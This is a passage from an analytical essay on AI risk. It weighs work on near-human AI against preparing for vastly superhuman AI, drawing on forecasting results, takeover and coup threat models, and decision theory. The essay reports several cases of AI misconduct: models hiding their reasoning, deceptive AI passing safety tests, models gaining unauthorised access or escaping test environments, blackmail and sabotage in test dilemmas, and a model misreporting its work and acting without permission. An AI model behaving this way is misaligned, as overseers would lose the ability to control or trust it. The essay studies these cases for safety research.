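Only the second term depends on the forecaster's skill. If q is 60% and a team of experts says 55%, the team's average score is 0.2425. A perfect forecaster would score 0.24, only 1% better. If human experts are usually this close, even a vastly superior mind could not beat them by much.

But q depends on what the forecaster knows. If better information split these 60% events into two equal groups, with true probabilities of 90% and 30%, the irreducible part of the score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15. Weather forecasters have made this kind of progress. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, thanks to better data, models and computers. Chaos still seems to prevent detailed forecasts more than about two weeks ahead. So a real limit can be well beyond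 current performance.

Narayanan and Kapoor turned their view into a prediction. AI, they wrote in 2025, would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has been comparing professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots since 2024, on questions about politics, economics and many other subjects. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results:

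| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead for the professionals means the bots typically gave that outcome a probability about 18% lower. A 0.26-point lead means a difference of about a quarter of one per cent.

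The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, although luck can easily affect individual rankings.

Other comparisons are similarly close. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from elite human "superforecasters" on that test. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance.

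Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed that result in *Not So Fast*. It reported that AI had not equalled its forecasters in a small sample of client work, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. It also argued that an AI that relies on prediction markets will overreact to news whenever the markets do. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to matching the best human forecasters, though he had argued a year earlier that they could not. One reason he gives is that the models can solve important open problems in mathematics.

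Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held so far, because the bots only tied with the professionals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, the summer comparison supports only "soon to be". If people are near the limit, the bots should level off at about the professionals' score; otherwise, they should pull ahead within a few seasons. The tie fits both possibilities, because the bots and the professionals could be equally good and still be far from the best possible score.

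Forecasting contests also test only part of what a powerful AI would need. An AI planning to seize power would have to predict what would happen if it took one action instead of another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI did significantly worse at such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think it is worse at them than top superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem in a computer strategy game, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see how the result differs. If AI remained weak at conditional questions, its forecasting scores would overstate its ability as a strategist. If it became much better at them than people, it could be a dangerous strategist even if it only matched people at predicting elections.

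Their prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, which researchers cannot ethically attempt on a large scale. A limit on this ability might also matter less than it seems. In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Paul Christiano said that an AI could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. It would then only need to find people who already wanted something it could offer.

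Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points to the history of chess as a warning. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Programs then improved until the human partner added little or nothing. People benefit from an AI's help only while they can tell when to overrule it or, if they can't tell, can trust it.

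### Mathematics and problems with checkable answers

Mathematics has almost no irreducible error, because a proof is either correct or not. If randomness in the world keeps AI near human level in other fields, AI should be able to go much further in mathematics.

In June 2026, the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that it fell short of top mathematicians. That summer, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. By the autumn an OpenAI system had solved one in 88 hours, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which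 dates from 1859. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also lists a proof of a more general version that people working without AI announced the same day.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI must stop at human level in every field. In a few months, AI went from below the best mathematicians to solving problems that generations of them had failed to solve. The results are weaker evidence of a vast gap between AI and people, because the human proof suggests that the Riemann hypothesis was within people's reach, and Claude had a human partner.

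They also come from a field where AI can practise. Patel argues that AI has surpassed the best humans within a few years wherever people can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and he expects the same in AI research. An AI advising a government can't practise this way because nobody can rerun a war a thousand times. Its ceiling may therefore be much lower in diplomacy.

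AI research might still provide a way past this obstacle, if AI could invent methods that need less practice. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, guesses that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also discusses, estimate that ideas in the field are getting harder to find. Both estimates are mainly about how fast AI research advances. Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings, but points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that they give no reason for someone who expected AI to hit a ceiling before superintelligence to change their mind. Automated researchers might still lack data from fields outside their own.

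Forecasts of "superintelligence" do not always imply a high ceiling. Tadepalli reports that the AI Futures Project sees a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. He calls this a prediction of superintelligence, but a system that only matched the experts could exist even if the ceiling is low. The AI Futures Project does expect AI to go further. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

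*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and scale. The mathematics results mostly concern direction, while the height of the ceiling on machine intelligence is a matter of scale. The results make it hard to defend a very low credence in a high ceiling, such as 1%, but they could be consistent with 30% or 80%.

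### Catastrophe without vast superiority

Hanson thought the risk depended mainly on an intelligence explosion, but several writers have described ways humans could lose control of the future without AI far above human level.

One danger depends on the number of AI systems. In an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers several hundred million copies of a human-level system. The copies would need money, human help and somewhere to run that people could not shut down. They could earn or steal the money, and Christiano has described how they might get the help. He added that if a government tried to shut such systems down, ordinary people might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

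However, large numbers of AI agents may be less useful than they appear. Smith notes that the technologist Ramez Naam considers swarms of agents less effective than many people believe. In the summer forecasting contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best bots roughly tied with the professionals. The full team only pooled its members' forecasts, so its result is weak evidence about copies that can divide up a job. But copies of one system share blind spots, so a defence that stops one may stop them all.

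People could also lose control gradually, without any AI attempting to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted, and those that kept relying on people might lose to competitors. Each replacement could look sensible by itself. As people lost economic power, they would also have less political influence to protect the power they had left.

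This route requires AI that is cheap and good enough, but not AI beyond human understanding. It would also unfold slowly enough for people to notice and respond, at least for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which would keep people necessary. The outcome may depend on whether a company with human controllers can compete with one without them.

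In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that advanced AI would confer, whether or not it escapes human control. An AI that understood biology or physics deeply enough might discover cheap and simple ways to cause mass death. Making AI obedient would not solve this, since a murderer could use an obedient system too. Nielsen is writing about superintelligence, and discovering a new weapon may well require it. Helping an amateur make a weapon that specialists already understand would take much less capability. But such a weapon might kill millions without causing extinction, so if the limit of machine intelligence is low, this route adds less to the risk of catastrophe than the number of possible attackers suggests.

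People could also use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who would follow orders. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Someone at an AI company could also build secret loyalties into military systems that pass every official test. Both plans would work with AI at about human level, as long as it was reliable and other people had put it in charge of enough weapons and government offices. The paper also warns that a small group could get exclusive access to superhuman strategy or weapons design, a danger that depends more on AI being able to go far above human level.

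A coup would leave some humans in control, so it would not necessarily count as a catastrophe. In the planner's calculation, it would mostly lower v, the value of the future, rather than p. It would become a catastrophe if the dictator later lost control of the AI systems.

These possibilities also make the risk share harder to interpret. Unless AI jumps straight past human level, even a high-ceiling world has a period when AI is roughly as capable as people, and a catastrophe could happen then. That catastrophe would count towards the high-ceiling world's risk share, even though AI far above human level didn't cause it.

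Let c again be the credence in a high ceiling, and let m be the chance that AI near the human level causes catastrophe, which for simplicity is the same in both worlds. Let s be the chance that vastly superhuman AI causes catastrophe if humanity survives long enough to build it. The fraction of all the risk that depends on vast superiority is then

c(1 − m)s / (m + c(1 − m)s)

The table shows this fraction when s is 50%.

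| Credence in a high ceiling | m = 2% | m = 10% | m = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 47% | 19% |
| 50% | 92% | 69% | 37% |
| 80% | 95% | 78% | 48% |

With a 20% credence in a high ceiling and m at 10%, high-ceiling worlds account for 58% of the total risk, but only 47% of the total depends on AI far above human level. The other 11 points come from dangers that people would also face in a low-ceiling world, so work on those dangers helps in both.

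The simplification may understate this. In a low-ceiling world, AI stays near human level indefinitely, so a gradual loss of influence has much more time to happen. In a high-ceiling world with fast progress, AI might stay near human level for only months.

### What the risk estimates cover

The table shows how much depends on m and s, but nobody appears to have published a survey or forecast in 2025 or 2026 that gives the risk of catastrophe separately for different levels of AI capability. The best-known earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did not do this either. It asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Two researchers could both answer 10% and favor very different plans, because one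 believes that AI will reach human level and be quite dangerous at that level, while the other believes that it has a one-in-five chance of becoming vastly superhuman and a 50% chance of destroying us if it does.

Christiano's recent warnings are more specific. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In his definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would pursue goals and be in charge on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. *AI accident is most likely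 reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). The three-year estimate therefore depends on what people do as well as on what AI can do.

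Another of Christiano's estimates comes closer to linking risk with capability. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows development. If this and his 10% estimate rest on the same assumptions, and only such a system could take over, then the chance that it would do so within the year is 10 divided by 33, or about 30%. If instead 2 of the 10 percentage points came from weaker systems in cases where superintelligence did not appear, the chance of takeover would be 24% with superintelligence and 3% without it. Christiano has not published such a split, and both versions fit what he said.

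Even the 30% would be an imperfect estimate of the danger from vastly superhuman AI. His threshold is the power to overthrow a government, so it already includes much of the danger. A system might reach that threshold through enormous intelligence, or through many copies and control of the right computers. A system that appeared near the end of the year would also have little time to act before the year ended.

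Takeover estimates also leave out some of the other routes. Christiano's definition excludes a dictator who stays in charge of loyal AI systems and a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon. It could include a gradual loss of human influence, but a process that takes decades would hardly show up in a three-year forecast. Short forecasts don't measure the ceiling either. If vastly superhuman AI arrived in 2035 and took over then, the three-year forecast would count that world as one without a takeover, even though its ceiling was high.

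## Are high-ceiling worlds lost whatever we do?

The leverage argument is a reason to move effort away from high-ceiling worlds only if humanity has very little chance of surviving them. In the two-world example, where the planner puts the chance of a high ceiling at 20%, the survival chance would have to be below about 13%. She doesn't know the true figure, but she might think the high-ceiling world is either hopeless, with a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, or dangerous, with a 30% chance. If she considers the hopeless case 47% likely, a little extra effort on the high-ceiling world is worth as much as on the other. If she considers it 90% likely, that effort is still worth about a quarter as much. She would have to be very confident that the high-ceiling world is hopeless to ignore it altogether.

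### Why people think these worlds are lost

Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by watching early versions fail, but this may not be possible with very capable AI. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Its makers need it to behave well in those situations, but they can safely watch it only in others. Good behaviour in a harmless test might mean that the AI has good goals, or only that it had nothing to gain by misbehaving. If it goes rogue at its first real opportunity, people may not get another try.

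Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks humanity would almost certainly fail if alignment had to work the first time, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments. A critic of the AI companies' plans cites Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Inventors had been improving steam pumps for seventy years, but pumps don't need brakes, so Cugnot didn't fit any, and he is said to have driven into a wall. He had a chance to learn from the crash, which humanity wouldn't have if alignment had to work the first time.

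Overseers may also be unable to tell good work from bad. If a system far beyond human ability proposes a way to align its successor, people can't check the proposal themselves, and they can't safely take the system's word for it. Reading the reasoning that models write out as they work now gives them some help, but it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

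Competition could defeat even a company that understands all this. A cautious company can stop when unsure, but its rivals may carry on, and each may take more risks for fear that another will gain power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to his staff in September 2026 about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be hard to reach.

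These three problems make each other worse, but it is still a strong claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. Some philosophers describe four ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers or a ban on research might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If it did become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals.

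A high ceiling rules out only the technical barriers, so alignment, oversight or a ban could still save humanity. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, humanity's chance of survival would be 27%. For the total to be as low as 1%, each would need a chance of about a third of one per cent. The three aren't independent, since companies in a race would neglect alignment and oversight and also resist a ban, so the total could be well below 27%. But a pessimist who doubts alignment research still has to explain why oversight and a ban would also fail.

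### Lost to research, open to politics

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, has acted on this distinction. It began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It started an ambitious new research programme in 2017 and conceded at the end of 2020 that the programme had largely failed. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

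MIRI's leaders gave two reasons for their political work. They had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In a poll that autumn, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AI with general human ability was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken the warnings more seriously than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader began by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its political work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it knew of no plan with better prospects. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later.

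A halt would not by itself solve alignment. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hoped people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds onto computers, so that smarter people could solve alignment. One reader of MIRI's announcement replied that copying minds was many decades away. Another warned that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage technical research. Someone at MIRI also dissented, arguing that research was still what the institute did best.

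MIRI kept the same target world but changed how it tries to raise p there. Suppose that alignment research has a 1% chance of success in a high-ceiling world and an international halt has a 10% chance, that the two are independent, and that either would be enough. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 10.9%. Raising the chance of a halt from 10% to 11% would add about one percentage point, while raising the chance of research success from 1% to 1.1% would add only 0.09 points.

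A planner who considered research alone would put this world's chance at 1% and give up on it. The 10% figure for a halt is only an illustration. If a halt were as unlikely as a technical solution, politics would offer no more hope than research.

### Making trial and error work

Wentworth concluded that people should focus on worlds where trial and error fails. Millidge replied in 2022 that people can influence whether it fails by building more secure environments for testing AI, looking inside models for signs of deception, and keeping dangerous material out of training data. He thinks making trial and error work is probably much easier than solving alignment without experiments.

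Suppose trial and error has a 20% chance of working in a high-ceiling world, and that humanity survives 60% of the time if it works and 1% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of survival is then 12.8%. Raising the chance that trial and error works from 20% to 25% would add about three percentage points. Doubling the chance of survival if it doesn't work, from 1% to 2%, would add only 0.8 points.

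Millidge also thinks some of the problems Wentworth describes have remedies. If developers keep revising an AI until it passes their safety tests, they may end up with one that passed by luck. Say that an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses at once, and a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. If the developers made their test so strict that an unsafe version passed only 0.25% of the time, the total risk would fall to about 5%. Millidge also suggests that developers hold some tests back, never train against them, and abandon the process if an AI fails one.

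A stricter test makes an AI less likely to pass by luck, but a deceptive AI that can recognise the test will pass it every time, however strict it is.

Millidge accepts another objection, that whether trial and error can work may be a fact about the world that nobody can change. But he points out that nobody knows whether this is so. The usual arguments for it depend on a sudden leap in ability, and he thinks at least one of the many proposed ways to make testing safer would probably help a little.

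In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents that bear on his hopes, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for a test, and a mistake in an outside contractor's setup let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents were small enough for Anthropic to study them and change its practices, which is how trial and error should work. But Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models. If companies can't remove faults they have found in systems they can study freely, trial and error is less likely to succeed with more dangerous systems.

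### Help from weaker AI

Holden Karnofsky's case for hope depends on a period when AI is about as capable as people. Such a period is likely even in a high-ceiling world. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

Karnofsky thinks aligning the first human-level systems could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. Companies could train some models to look for dangers in others, attack their own systems to find hidden faults, and use information about a model's internal states in its training. If these measures worked, huge numbers of aligned copies could do alignment research, repair security holes and help enforce safety standards. They might also find evidence of danger strong enough to persuade governments to act. The large number of copies that makes human-level AI dangerous would then help humanity.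 Karnofsky concludes that our chances of success are not so low that improvements make little difference, and that every improvement helps.

He also lists the main objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for any of this to happen. Even human-level systems might have ambitious goals of their own. A few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones far outnumbered them. Karnofsky thinks each of these is less than 50% likely, but together they could still justify considerable pessimism. If each independently had a 40% chance of being true, and any one would be fatal, humanity would have only a 22% chance of avoiding all three. That is still above the 13% at which the planner would switch to the low-ceiling world.

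The period between human-level AI and far more capable systems might also be short. Karnofsky cites an analysis implying that it could last only months. Human-level AI could do a lot of safety research in that time, but it could also speed up the research that makes AI more dangerous.

Suppose each generation of AI helps to align the next, and getting from human level to the ceiling takes ten such handovers. If each has a 90% chance of going well, all ten go well about 35% of the time. At 95% the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. Modest gains in reliability, which researchers could pursue on today's systems, might therefore make a large difference in a high-ceiling world. But the later handovers would probably be less reliable because people would be less able to check them, and a single bad one could be fatal.

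### How far alignment training carries over

Work on near-human systems helps in both kinds of world only if its results carry over to more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. He has said he would not expect us to fail if alignment only required training away faults that are easy to detect. The critic who wrote about Cugnot disagrees even with that, because a company might align a model just short of the dangerous level, scale it up, and find that its methods had stopped working because of problems it could have fixed if it had been able to try again.

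In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far training carries over between situations. They put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to 1%.

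A set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and wanted advice, worked just as well. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on cases like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public model trained partly on such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

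These results make it somewhat more likely that good behaviour taught to a near-human system will extend to situations its makers never thought of. They don't show what an AI would do if it could really take over, because all the dilemmas were harmless and people could recognise the right answer. The researchers needed a separate audit to discover that some of the training had suppressed the bad behaviour without removing its cause. This supports Millidge's advice to hold some tests back, but such tests will reveal less if models get better at hiding their reasoning.

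By December 2026 Lindsey, who is also at Anthropic, had written that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some methods carry over and others don't. Lindsey's account is a reason to lower the survival chance in a high-ceiling world, because training that fails to carry over from one task to another is unlikely to hold in a far more capable mind. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments are more informative about traction, the planner's d. Small changes in the training data produced very different results, so researchers have something they can improve.

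AI systems might find such improvements themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that tried to reduce ten measurable faults in another model, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours each, did worse on the same problems. Giving the automated researchers the humans' ideas to start from did not improve their results.

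This is good evidence for Karnofsky's hope that AI can do useful alignment research, but a model 4.7 times as large may be only slightly more capable. The automated researchers also worked on faults that a standard test can measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with harder tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where human judges might miss an automated researcher's mistakes. Aligning vastly superhuman AI would probably involve many tasks like that, so the experiment gives more reason for hope about the early handovers than about the late ones.

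Two of the best-known interpretability teams have effectively bet that work on current systems will carry over. Lewis Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models in full and now chooses problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey's team has shifted towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. If the bet is wrong, the field will have fewer people working on problems that arise only in a high-ceiling world.

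### If the problem is hard

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, objects to planning only for the cases that look manageable. He finds it disturbingly plausible that alignment is extremely hard, and is disturbed by how many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". He separates the problem itself, which nature sets, from how competently civilisation responds to it. The overall chance of success is then

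Σ P(problem) × P(success given that problem)

summed over all the problems humanity might face. The ceiling on machine intelligence belongs to the first term, which nobody can change. Hopelessness is a claim about the second, which depends partly on what people do.

Carlsmith objects to writing off hard cases, but he isn't asking for most of the effort to go to the hardest ones. He wants extra effort to go where it has the highest expected value, and accepts that safety under worst-case assumptions may not be the best target. Trying to improve the odds in hard cases doesn't require any of the hopeful assumptions Yudkowsky warned about.

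He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime safely, which represents progress on safety, and a weak flashlight to find it with, which represents the ability to evaluate risk. They can also stand still, which represents restraint. If the lamp works slowly, the explorers can still survive by looking carefully and waiting. Similarly, in a world where alignment is hard, survival would depend more on evaluation and restraint than on research that makes AI safer. People might avoid catastrophe by never building superintelligence. The planner would count that as success in p, though v could be much lower.

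OpenAI showed both evaluation and restraint in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than the previous model in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

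The regression is a reason for pessimism about high-ceiling worlds, because it shows that a more capable model can be less well aligned even when its makers try to prevent this. But the tests found the problem, and OpenAI gave up a valuable product by cancelling the model, which is a reason for optimism. A system far better at deception might still have passed the tests. OpenAI also turned to future models that it expected to be even more capable, so withholding this one did not keep AI below a dangerous level.

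In August, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, stricter safety requirements have also slowed its releases. A leading company can evidently stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, so competition does not rule out all restraint. However, the second pause lasted eleven days, and if alignment is hard, a company might have to wait for years while its competitors carried on. The pauses therefore raise the chance of surviving a high-ceiling world mainly if a short delay would be enough.

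During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety measures before continuing any training of this kind. The company eventually aims for a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The evidence would have to come mostly from weaker systems, so it would be least reliable for the first model capable of taking over.

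## Should small and uncertain probabilities steer the decision?

Both arguments rely on expected value. The planner multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Few people object to this when the probabilities are moderate and well supported. It is more controversial when a probability is extremely small or largely a guess, as the probability of a high ceiling is.

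### A tiny chance of something vast

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses a short dialogue to illustrate the trouble with small probabilities, a problem Yudkowsky had named in a blog post two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

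One reply is that doubt should grow with the size of the promise. Pascal reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. He gets into trouble when he accepts the same probability for every promise, however large. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest a "many muggers" reply. The mugger's story is only one of countless far-fetched ways to gain a vast reward, and in some of them Pascal gains it by keeping his wallet.

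In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that even the tiniest chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain. Hayden Wilkinson accepts this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, or on research with a minuscule chance of letting blissful lives continue forever. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

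Wilkinson's simplest argument, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, is a chain of trades. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion people seems better than saving one person for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After about 14 million trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, although every trade looked like an improvement. He concedes that an opponent could refuse one of the trades and consider that a minor drawback.

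He considers a different argument much stronger:

1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then at some tiny probability, a long shot is no better than a certain modest good, however large the prize.
2. The total value of the world includes events that nobody can now change, such as the lives people led in the ancient Indus Valley. We know little about those lives, so an uncertain amount of value belongs in the total for both options.
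3. If that uncertainty is wide enough and the prize is large enough, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given total than the certain good does. It is then the better option.
4. Now suppose that years of research revealed exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. Whatever the answer, it would add the same fixed amount to both options, and the long shot would again be no better.
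5. Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore prefer the long shot while knowing that any possible discovery would remove the preference.

The third step is the least obvious. A small certain gain raises the world's total value above a given level only if the value of the past fell just short of that level, which is unlikely when the past's value could be almost anything. The long shot still has a tiny chance of raising the total above that level even if the past fell far short. This step works only if extreme values are fairly likely, and Wilkinson accepts that people may know enough about some past events to rule such values out. Russell (2021) also found, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, that the general principles behind the argument conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions can still support it.

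### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton takes the opposite view, that people should treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if they could not happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same in a letter of 1714. Monton's main reason is that people live only once. The usual defence of expected value is that the average result of a bet approaches its expected value as the gambler repeats it. But nobody can repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion bet enough times in one life for that to happen.

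Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing for choices about one's own life than for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and if they all take long shots, some will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value across a series of decisions. However, these replies only work if there are many separate bets. AI safety researchers all face the same ceiling on machine intelligence, so if it is low, the bets of everyone who prepared only for a high one will fail together.

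Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain a more basic problem with Monton's proposal in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Any outcome can be divided into more detailed ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a probability below any threshold Monton might choose. To fix this, they suggest disregarding only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. But under that rule, near the threshold, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives can count for no more than an almost identical chance of creating one.

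Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such choices must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and they think each of these options has drawbacks.

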